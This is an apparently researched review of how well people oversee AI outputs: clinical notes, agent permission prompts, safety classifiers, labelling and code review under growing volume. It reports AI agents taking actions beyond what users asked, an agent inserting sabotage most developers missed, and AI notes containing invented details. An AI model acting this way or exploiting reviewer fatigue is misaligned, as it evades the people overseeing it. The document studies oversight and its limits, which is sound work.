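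Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of less experienced physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same patients and wrote their own notes. The overseeing physicians didn't know whether a person or the AI had written each note.

Overseeing the AI took about 40% less of a physician's time than conducting a full text consultation. That figure is approximate because it compares these physicians with others in an earlier study. The AI's notes took slightly longer to review than notes written by people, probably because they were much longer.

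The overseers sent the AI's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. They edited often and, across all three groups of notes, judged that about 40% of sections needed a change for a clinically significant reason, most often in the plan. Many edits to the AI's notes only shortened the text, for instance by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis.

These edits brought no measurable benefit overall. Independent physicians compared the AI's notes before and after editing, and their ratings of the diagnoses improved in 4 of the 60 scenarios, got worse in 13 and stayed the same in 43, possibly because there was little to correct. An AI grader judged the system's leading diagnosis correct in 82% of scenarios, so a change had more chances to make it worse than to improve it. Vedadi and colleagues also suspect that the rating scales, designed for human-written notes, may not work well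 for AI-written ones. Even so, the independent physicians approved of the overseer's final decision in only half of the AI scenarios, usually objecting that the overseer hadn't edited the note appropriately.

Finding some of the errors in the notes required the kind of comparison that makes delocalised defects hard to find. In one scenario, the AI left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. The note makes sense by itself, and a reviewer can see that the symptom is missing only by checking the transcript. Vedadi and colleagues say that the overseeing physicians consistently corrected details the AI had made up or got wrong, but this is based on a qualitative reading of the edits. The study didn't plant errors or report the share that were caught, so it doesn't show how many the physicians missed.

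In interviews after the study, seven of the overseers described reviewing and editing the notes as hard work. Vedadi and colleagues hypothesize that the AI's longer notes may have increased cognitive load, but they found no significant relationship between a note's length and its ratings. The AI also asked about more of the important symptoms than either group of clinicians, so some of the extra text was information that a physician would want.

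## Reviewing AI outputs one after another: permission prompts and labels

A permission prompt is much shorter than a clinical note or a code change, and often shows a single command. The burden on the reviewer comes from the number of prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask a developer to approve dozens or hundreds of actions in a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

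The permission studies below are the most direct evidence on sequence length because they recorded how people responded to real or scripted requests from an AI agent. Some of the labelling studies asked people to label tweets, so those results apply to AI outputs only by analogy.

### One dangerous command per session

The largest study of permission prompts appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

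The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides which of the agent's actions to block. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

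| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused only about 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed, so having them check those commands would have added little protection.

Testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in the session, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. But this drop accounts for only a small part of the misses. If testers had refused 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have got through. Most of the misses would therefore have happened in short sessions too, perhaps because testers brought a habit of quick approval from their own work or formed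 one within the first few prompts.

Anthropic doesn't say how often testers refused safe commands, so the published results don't give d′ or the criterion. Suppose testers began by refusing 3% of safe prompts, the share of all prompts that Claude Code users reject. Their d′ would then have been 0.93 early in the session. Several changes could have lowered the hit rate to 5%:

- If testers got worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, they might still have refused 3% of safe prompts, and d′ would have fallen to 0.24.
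- If d′ stayed the same and their criterion rose, they would have refused about 0.5% of safe prompts.
- If they approved 70% of prompts without reading them and judged the rest as before, they would have refused 0.9% of safe prompts.

Only the last of these is approval fatigue in the strict sense. Testers' verdicts alone would hardly distinguish it from a higher criterion, because the two differ by only four safe prompts in a thousand. The time testers spent on each prompt would be more informative.

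### Did the number of prompts cause the drop?

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random. If it didn't, the people who saw the command late may have differed from those who saw it early.

Anthropic's refusal rate could fall from 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 prompts without any tester becoming tired or careless. Suppose half the testers are careful and refuse 29% of dangerous commands, while the other half are quick and refuse 5%, and neither rate changes during a session. If both halves see the dangerous command early, the refusal rate is 17%. If only the quick testers get through 50 prompts, the late rate is 5%. Sessions with many prompts may also have involved different tasks or different dangerous commands.

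The late refusal rate of 5% is less precise than the size of the study suggests. If the rate in the middle of sessions was between 5% and 17%, at most about 300 testers saw the command after 50 or more prompts, because a larger group would have pulled the overall rate below 13.6%. The 5% would then represent at most about 15 refusals. If the group had only 40 testers, two refusals would give 5%, and the true late rate could be nearly as high as the early one.

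A better design would randomly assign the dangerous command's position before each session, for example to the 10th, 50th or 100th prompt. Every tester would have to face at least 100 prompts, because otherwise those who stopped early would drop out of the later groups. The researchers would rotate the same dangerous commands through all the positions and also record refusals of safe prompts at those positions. Two groups of about 105 testers each would give an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 17% to 5%, so a study with 1,053 testers could compare several positions.

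Even if the dangerous command appeared at a random position, testers who had seen more prompts before it would also have worked longer. To separate the two effects, the researchers could give one group 20 prompts in an hour and another group 100, and show both groups the dangerous command at the end of the hour. If the second group refused it less often, that would show that the number of prompts matters apart from the time worked. Planting several dangerous commands in each session would show how each tester's responses change, but dangerous commands would then be less rare, and a tester who noticed one might start looking for others.

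### Who ran the study, and on whom

Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. It has a commercial interest in them, because it sells Claude Code and an agent that doesn't stop for approval can work for longer. This is no reason to doubt the counts, but Anthropic chose the commands, the test environment and the comparison, and published only a summary of the methods.

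The testers were not working on their own code, so a harmful command would have had no consequences for them. They might have been more careful with their own files. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

It is also unclear how many of the testers could recognise a dangerous command. Anthropic describes them as "paid professional testers" in its text but as paid developers in a chart caption, which Willison (2026) quotes in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A tester who doesn't know what a command does is as likely to approve it at the first prompt as at the 60th. Willison, a software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but notes that it still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands.

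The classifier did less well on a harder set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic's earlier post reported that it missed 17% of these cases and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The tester study compared the classifier with people who mostly clicked "approve", so it doesn't show how the classifier compares with a person who reads every prompt.

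### Approvals in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier post. Neither figure measures the hit rate, the share of bad actions that users reject, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The rise could reflect less careful users, better agents, or a change in which actions trigger a prompt.

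The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts a task. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people scrutinise plans more than prompts. That is plausible, because plans come up less often and users see them while they can still change the direction of the work. But users also have more reasons to reject a plan. They may reject a safe one because they prefer another approach, whereas a routine command gives them little to object to. The contrast would be better evidence of inattention if Anthropic had compared plans and prompts with the same share of faults.

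Many users avoid the prompts. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had created a rule that automatically approved some shell commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. People who avoid the prompts in these ways don't appear in any measure of how well reviewers detect faults late in a session.

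Anthropic also compared manual and automatic approval in real sessions. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Flagged sessions are also a small and unusual part of the total.

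For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default (people could choose more than one answer). About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

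About 77% of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. If they do, a hit rate measured on ordinary-looking commands would understate how well they catch obvious danger. But the low refusal rate for clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's study gives some reason to doubt these answers. Salerno and colleagues also suspect that more people have become less careful than say so, citing eye-tracking research in which developers didn't review the way they said they would.

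Of the 290 public reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 158 are confirmed incidents of harm, and the rest are demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet caused damage. The paper lists user review as a cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not given the user enough information to judge the action, so at least six reports had both causes. Users might have read every word of such a prompt and still approved, because it showed the command but not what the command would do to the files.

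The researchers attribute users' automatic approval to the number of prompts, but they had no comparison group of users who saw fewer prompts, and people rarely write a public report when an approval goes well. Model errors contributed to 168 of the reports and failures in the surrounding software to 218, so poor review was seldom the only cause.

### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

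The hit rate was much higher in a browser game where players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, about ten decisions per run. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. In 7% of cases the player approved everything.

Some players caught threats by blocking almost everything. Of all players, 35.2% caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked one particular harmless command 59% of the time. The post doesn't give an overall false-alarm rate, so the game's results can't be converted into d′ either.

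The game's hit rate of about 67% is nearly five times that of Anthropic's testers, but the two rates measure different things. About 34% of the game's commands were threats, while a tester who saw 50 prompts saw only one planted command (2%). Rarity alone makes people more likely to miss a threat. Players also knew they were looking for threats and lost points for errors, whereas testers thought they were doing coding work. The players were volunteers, many of whom came from the technology forum Hacker News, and one person may account for several runs.

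Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of those that accessed things outside the task, such as stored credentials. The destructive commands are probably closer to the "clearly dangerous" ones in Anthropic's study. If the testers in that study knew about as much as the players, most of their misses came from not looking closely rather than from not understanding the command, but the two groups' knowledge may have differed widely.

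Players also did worse when they needed evidence from outside the prompt. Three of the commands could be judged only by using the agent's log, shown directly above the prompt. Players missed 52.5% of these, compared with 28.4% of other threats of the same general type. Code reviewers face a similar difficulty when they can see a fault only by comparing two files.

In runs of every length, players tended to improve over the first few commands and then miss more threats towards the end. This resembles the late drop in Anthropic's study, but it happened over about ten decisions instead of 50. The game's author suggests that players may have rushed as the clock ran out. A tester in Anthropic's study could also have hurried to finish, which is another reason to vary the number of prompts separately from the time remaining.

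### Rules set in advance

If too many prompts make people careless, reducing the number might help them judge the rest. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of doing this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and booking travel. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

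One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model had already allowed eight of the required actions and sent the remaining ten to the participant. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | AI model screens first | Own standing rules |
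|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that were overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Fewer prompts did not improve protection. After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those asked to approve every action (confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The difference of about 14.5 points from the AI-screened group was less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

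The rules themselves let through few overreach actions, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, a person explicitly approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and no useful ones, 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

It is unclear why these participants approved so much at the prompt. They may have felt that setting rules had already protected them, but Yan didn't test this. They also saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about, so the 66.8% covers a different set of decisions from the other groups' figures. Yan randomly assigned 16 of them alongside the other groups and recruited the rest later. The gap was similar without the later recruits.

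The group with AI screening is more informative about the number of prompts. These people saw all seven overreach actions among ten prompts instead of 18, and spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of eight. Yet they approved slightly more of the overreach than people who judged all 18. The difference could be due to chance, and the screening had removed easy cases that might have made the overreach stand out. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to cause approval fatigue. The average session took around 11 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether cutting 100 prompts to 50 would help.

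Approving overreach wasn't always a mistake. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have found useful. Without that action, the group's approval rate for overreach falls from 40% to 32%. Yan's results for this group do allow a rough calculation of discriminability, because they show how often people stopped both overreach (59.6%, the hit rate) and actions the task required (5.9%, the false-alarm rate). These rates give a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.66, which means people clearly leaned towards approval before any long sequence could have caused it.

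Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, even though those with standing rules blocked the least. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to how well they supervised the assistant.

### Labels late in a session

People who label data for AI systems also work through long sequences of short items. On crowdsourcing platforms, a small minority of workers usually does most of the work, so many labels come from people who have spent hours on the same task.

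Beck, Eckman and colleagues found that the more statements people had labelled, the less likely they were to call the next one hateful or offensive (summarised in Beck 2025, *Improving Annotation Quality*). The effect was statistically significant but small, and in the same direction as the fall in recall rates among mammogram readers.

A mammogram reading can be checked against a later diagnosis, but people disagree about what counts as hateful, so a statement often has no correct label to check against. The drop could mean that annotators missed hateful statements or that they stopped over-reporting them. They may also have changed their standard for what is offensive after reading many examples. To find out which happened, a team could repeat some statements at the beginning and end of the session and mix in a few with labels that nearly everyone accepts.

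Screen layout can also affect labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports an earlier experiment in which people judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. When the two questions appeared on separate screens, people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech if that question came first and 39.3% if it came second. A company that changes its labelling screen midway through a project could mistake the effect of question order for fatigue.

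The work required to report an error can also affect how often people report one. *Bias in the Loop*, a study in Beck's dissertation, found that people checking labels presented as AI suggestions were less likely to correct a label if flagging it meant they also had to supply the right value. A reviewer who has doubts about the 40th item may let it pass because correcting it takes longer than accepting it. An agent's permission prompt can discourage refusals in a similar way, since refusing interrupts the work.

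*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that attitudes to AI mattered more than demographic factors. People who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably, and those who favoured automation relied too much on its suggestions. Two teams with equally long batches could therefore catch quite different shares of the errors because their reviewers have different attitudes to AI. Financial incentives had no consistent effect on performance. This counts somewhat against the idea that reviewers miss errors only because careful checking isn't worth their while, though a larger payment might have worked.

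### One action for several records

Labelling software can reduce the number of decisions by predicting the answers. *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling Through an AI Assisted Interface* (2021) describes an assistant that predicts the most probable labels for each example. In a study, 54 participants worked faster and more accurately with its help. They still dealt with one example at a time, so the results don't show what happens when a single action labels several records.

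In bulk labelling, one decision applies to many records. Suppose software sorts 1,000 records into 100 groups of ten and proposes one label for each group, and 3% of the records are in the wrong group. If these errors are independent, about 26% of the groups contain at least one. The reviewer makes 100 decisions instead of 1,000, but must still read all ten records in each group to find the 30 misplaced ones. A reviewer who reads only two records per group will see about six of the 30.

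Reviewing records in groups saves clicks, but it is safe only if people keep reading the records or the groups are so accurate that they don't need to. The software is most likely to group records that look alike on the surface, and a reviewer who glances at the group may see the same resemblance. A wrong decision about a group of ten also adds ten errors of the same kind to the data. A model trained on those labels could learn that mistake more easily than it would learn from ten unrelated errors.

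Showing records together might help when the differences between them are the main clue, since the odd one out is easier to see beside the others. But people may also judge a record by its neighbours instead of on its own merits. A fair test would give reviewers the same records and AI predictions, singly or in groups, and plant known errors in both conditions. It would need to measure how many records people read as well as how many they labelled, because they could work much faster either by clicking less or by reading less.

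## When AI output grows faster than review capacity

Smaller batches and slower reading both take more reviewer time, and AI tools can multiply the items to review without giving reviewers more time. The queue formulas below come from general queueing theory. The field evidence comes from software teams, which record who reviewed a change but rarely which faults the reviewer missed.

### The arithmetic of a queue

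Review capacity is the reviewer time available in a period at the depth of checking required. The share of it in use is:

utilisation = (items per day × minutes per item) ÷ reviewer minutes per day

Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing other people's code, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026). That is 48 to 72 minutes of an eight-hour day. Suppose ten developers each spend an hour a day on review, which gives the team 600 minutes. If the team produces 20 changes a day and each needs 24 minutes of review, the reviews take 480 minutes, or 80% utilisation of the available time.

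Some changes still have to wait, because they arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. A reviewer with nothing to do at ten o'clock can't save that time for a rush at three. As utilisation approaches 100%, there is less and less slack for clearing one rush before the next. In the simplest model, one reviewer receives items at random and the review times vary widely (they follow an exponential distribution). The average wait before a review starts is then:

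wait = minutes per item × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

| Utilisation | Average wait for a 24-minute review |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24 minutes |
| 80% | 1.6 hours |
| 90% | 3.6 hours |
| 95% | 7.6 hours |
| 99% | 39.6 hours |

Raising utilisation from 80% to 90% adds an eighth to the work but more than doubles the wait. The table gives waits in reviewing hours, so the calendar wait is much longer if the reviewer works only an hour a day on reviews. Waits would be shorter if ten reviewers shared one queue, because each change would go to whoever is free, but they would still rise steeply near 100% utilisation. Repeat reviews can raise utilisation to that level. If 5 of the 20 daily changes need a second full review, it rises from 80% to 100%.

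### Twice as many changes

Now suppose AI tools raise the team's output to 40 changes a day, while review time stays at 600 minutes. Full reviews would take 960 minutes. The team has three ways to handle the 360-minute shortfall.

| Response | Reviews per day | Minutes per review | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the queue grow | 25 | 24 | 15 more changes wait each day |
| Spend less time on each change | 40 | 15 | Reviewers check less thoroughly |
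| Leave some changes out | 25 | 24 | 15 changes a day get no human review |

If the queue grows for 20 working days, 300 changes will be waiting and a new one will wait 12 days for a reviewer. Few teams could let that continue. The other two responses would still take up all the available review time, so waits would remain long. To return to 80% utilisation, the team would have to cut reviews to 12 minutes or skip half the changes.

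Whether short reviews of every output or full reviews of half of them miss fewer faults depends on how quickly reviewers find faults. If detection follows the curve in Lijo's model of checking and a 24-minute review catches 70% of faults, a 12-minute review catches about 45%. Short reviews of everything would therefore catch more than full reviews of a randomly chosen half, which would catch only 35% of all the faults. Full reviews would catch more if the team could pick out a riskier half that contains more than about 65% of the faults.

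That calculation assumes reviewers start finding faults in the first minute. If they need ten minutes to understand a change, a 12-minute review would catch only about 16% of faults, and fully reviewing a random half of the changes would be better.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

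Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
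| Pull requests, for every 100 before | 100 | 310 |
| Of these, with a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Of these, with no human review | 11 | 99 |

The last two rows multiply the shares by the volume, assuming both cover the same periods. By this estimate, people commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

About half of all pull requests received a silent approval, meaning a human approved them without commenting, both before and after. The median reviewer continued to comment on about three a month while silently approving roughly twice as many. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so these figures don't show how much less time people spent on each change.

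Pull requests also took longer to merge for a while. During 2025, the 90th percentile of time from first commit to merge rose to about 66 hours, before falling in early 2026. For pull requests with a written human comment, it rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because fewer pull requests received written human comments and because the company began approving some automatically after an AI review. A manager who looked only at the overall figure could have thought reviews were getting faster when more were being skipped.

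The company labelled the pull requests it attributed to AI, which made up about 90% of all pull requests by the end. After the mandate, the labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size. He and his colleagues see this as a sign of the bottleneck. But the difference doesn't measure queue length, because the other pull requests that month went to the same busy reviewers. Reviewers may also have found AI-written code harder to judge. They left about 9% more comments on it, though it didn't go through more rounds of review.

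The company paid for AI tools without usage limits, so its output may have grown more than most firms' would. The study also had no comparison company, and its figures for the whole review process show a trend without isolating its cause.

### Do flat revert rates show that quality held?

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that undid an earlier change also fell slightly. The researchers take these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out slower or less visible harm.

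The merge rate is weak evidence for the same reason that any other approval rate is. Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge, but a revert requires someone to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change and undo that change instead of writing a fix. A security weakness that nobody has exploited, or code that is hard to maintain, may never lead to a revert.

The revert figures also don't link each revert to the change it undid, so they don't show whether people undid AI-written changes less often. AI-labelled pull requests were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts, but that may only mean that people rarely use AI to undo a change.

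The increase in bug fixes is harder to reconcile with unchanged quality. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes may have repaired faults in new AI-written code or in older code, and the data can't separate the two. In the week after merging an AI-labelled pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. This suggests they were busier in general, though the comparison excludes fixes by anyone else.

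Quality might have held because AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or because people skipped mainly the safe changes. Human review may also never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts. To find out, the company could slowly re-review a random sample of merged changes and compare the faults among changes that had received a comment, a silent approval or no human review. Without such a check, a failing review process can go unnoticed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this condition oversight saturation and warns that it can begin long before any particular failure gets through.

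### Comments per thousand lines

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent auditors question AI developers about their work, without AI help. If nobody responsible can explain an important part, the developers would have to pause that work and any release that depends on it. They support this partly with a study of 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI, which compared the first quarter of 2024 with the period from October 2025 to June 2026.

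| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI use detected | June 2026, AI use detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests with a human review | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published counts. Comments per 1,000 lines fell by more than half, but comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter, so most of the first decline came from larger pull requests. Comments per 1,000 lines has the same weakness as defect density in the Cisco study, because extra lines lower it even if the reviewer reads them all. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which may need few comments. Reviewers could still be paying less attention, since a longer change usually contains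 more to question.

AI-written pull requests were typically about eight percentage points less likely to have a human review. That gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave more weight to repositories with more regular contributors, instead of counting every pull request equally. A few busy repositories with little review may therefore explain the gap.

Human review fell more sharply for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about 49% of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. In repositories that were active throughout, the rate fell less, to around 40%. The researchers didn't examine what these accounts submitted or whether AI had written it, so some of the unreviewed changes may have been routine.

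The study looked for three signs of AI use: markers that coding tools leave in the record of a change, accounts belonging to AI agents, and branch names that begin with a tool's name. (A branch is a separate copy of the code in which someone prepares a change.) It found AI use in 17% of pull requests by mid-2026. The true share is probably higher, because some tools leave no marker by default, and a common way of merging changes erases the markers.

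Branch names are also an unreliable sign of AI use. When the researchers checked samples identified by branch name alone, they could confirm AI use in 95% of those with the prefix "codex/" but only 42% of those with "claude/". Requiring confirmation barely changed the overall share, so false detections matter much less than missed ones. The group with no detected AI use probably includes a good deal of AI-written code, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

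### How people review AI-written changes

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written in popular open-source repositories. AI agents alone had reviewed another 23%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. But the researchers counted a pull request with no comments as unreviewed, even if someone had approved it. If the company with the doubling target counted reviews the same way, its human-reviewed share would be 21% instead of 68%.

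They also compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in the same repositories and found that people visibly took part in 30.1% and 30.8% of them, respectively. The kind of participation differed more. Among reviewed pull requests, people worked without AI reviewers on 8% of the agent-written ones and 25% of the human-written ones. About 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on human-written changes. Someone who sends such an instruction may have found a fault in the code or only seen that a test failed.

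He and colleagues likewise found that AI-labelled pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month. This result and the weighted comparison by Bodkin and colleagues suggest that reviewers don't skip changes simply because AI wrote them. Coverage more likely fell because volume grew, although undetected AI use could hide a real difference in review rates.

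AI-written changes may also take more work to review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. They also surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about when they would review an AI-written pull request. Respondents wanted a clear purpose, a limited scope, testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. Without these, they said they were more likely to postpone or reject the change. The answers are self-reported, but they suggest that contributors could shorten each review by meeting these conditions.

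AI reviewers can take over some of the checking, but someone has to judge their comments. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) studied 31,073 exchanges with the AI reviewer CodeRabbit and found that developers rejected 56.3% of its comments. Some were wrong, and others were redundant or outside the scope of the change.

In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers handed review to AI agents more than any other supervisory task. Some still read the code after several rounds of AI review because, as one put it, "agents and humans catch different types of errors." Others kept some supervision for themselves to keep understanding the work.

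*The End of Code Review*, a position paper, argues that agents should replace human reviewers. It claims that mandatory human review of AI-written code gives an appearance of assurance while slowing delivery. He and colleagues' figures support the point about delay, but they don't show that AI reviewers catch as many faults as people do. Bodkin and colleagues argue against such proposals, saying that AI review can't substitute for human understanding until someone proves it adequate.

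### Supervising several agents at once

A developer who runs several agents has a capacity limit too. Researchers who study human control of robots call the number that one person can manage "fan-out". Suppose each agent works alone for a certain time (the neglect time) and then needs the person's attention for a certain time (the interaction time):

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

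If an agent works alone for 10 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, fan-out is 3, because the developer can attend to two other agents while the first one works. This leaves the developer no spare time, so if agents need help at irregular moments, some will have to wait.

Reviewing the code lowers the limit. If each round also needs 10 minutes of review, interaction time rises to 15 minutes and fan-out falls to 1.7. An agent that can work alone for longer doesn't necessarily raise fan-out. If it works for 20 minutes and produces twice as much to discuss and review, fan-out is still 1.7.

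To test how many agents people run in practice, Long and colleagues gave 16 developers 20 minutes to complete six coding tasks with their usual kind of tools, and another 20 minutes to complete a similar set with a dashboard that planned the work and showed which agents needed attention. At their busiest moment, the developers ran an average of 2.31 agents without the dashboard and 3.25 with it, and they finished 63% more tasks per minute with it. But they didn't have to review or merge the code, so the results don't show that three agents is a safe number for someone who must also check the output. The developers also didn't feel significantly more in control with the dashboard, or significantly more successful at redirecting the agents.

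Before the experiment, 14 of the 16 participants said switching between sessions was mentally taxing, and 11 said they had missed changes in an agent's status. In the researchers' earlier interviews, one developer said working on several features at once left the brain "fried quickly". These reports come from small groups at one company, and most people in the experiment were fairly new to running agents in parallel.

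Measuring mental strain also doesn't show how many faults people miss. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, in which 94% failed to detect sabotage an agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed a warning, 56% accepted malicious code. Neither that study nor the dashboard experiment shows whether a developer catches fewer faults with three agents than with one.

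## Limits on items and minutes in safety-critical work

Software teams mostly decide for themselves how much one person should review, but regulators and professional bodies have published limits for cervical screening, airport security and breast screening. Some limit the items a checker may review in a day, and others limit the minutes before a break. The evidence concerns microscope slides and X-ray images, so it applies to AI outputs only by analogy. Cervical screening is the closest match, because US laboratories have used machines since 2003 to choose which parts of a slide the reviewer sees, and the legal limit also covers this machine-assisted review.

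### One hundred slides a day

In a Pap test, a clinician collects cells from the cervix, and a trained screener searches them under a microscope for signs of cancer or its precursors. In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported that cut-price laboratories gave their screeners an incentive to rush. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, credits that story with helping to bring about a 1988 law that tightened the regulation of American laboratories. Before the law, some laboratories paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

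The resulting rule appears in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. One person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, counting every laboratory they work for, and must take at least eight hours over them. Anyone who examines slides for less than eight hours has a lower maximum:

maximum slides = 100 × hours spent examining slides ÷ 8

The rule therefore limits pace as well as volume. At 12.5 slides an hour, each slide gets an average of 4.8 minutes. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspects laboratories, told Paxton that a laboratory with a single slide a year could break the rule by screening it in four minutes.

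Laboratories may not use 100 slides as a target. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener and reassess it at least every six months, by comparing the screener's abnormal findings with the supervisor's and using a second review of 10% of the cases the screener judged negative. The second review can reveal abnormalities the screener missed, which a slide count can't. But Bredt estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had a personal limit of the full 100, so these limits rarely restricted anyone to fewer slides.

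The number came from expert consensus, according to *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation by a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the College of American Pathologists' cytopathology committee, told Paxton that the original numbers had no scientific backing, but she credits workload limits with part of the improvement in screening since 1988. Laboratories also began checking past results and monitoring abnormal rates more carefully, so the improvement doesn't show how much the limit contributed.

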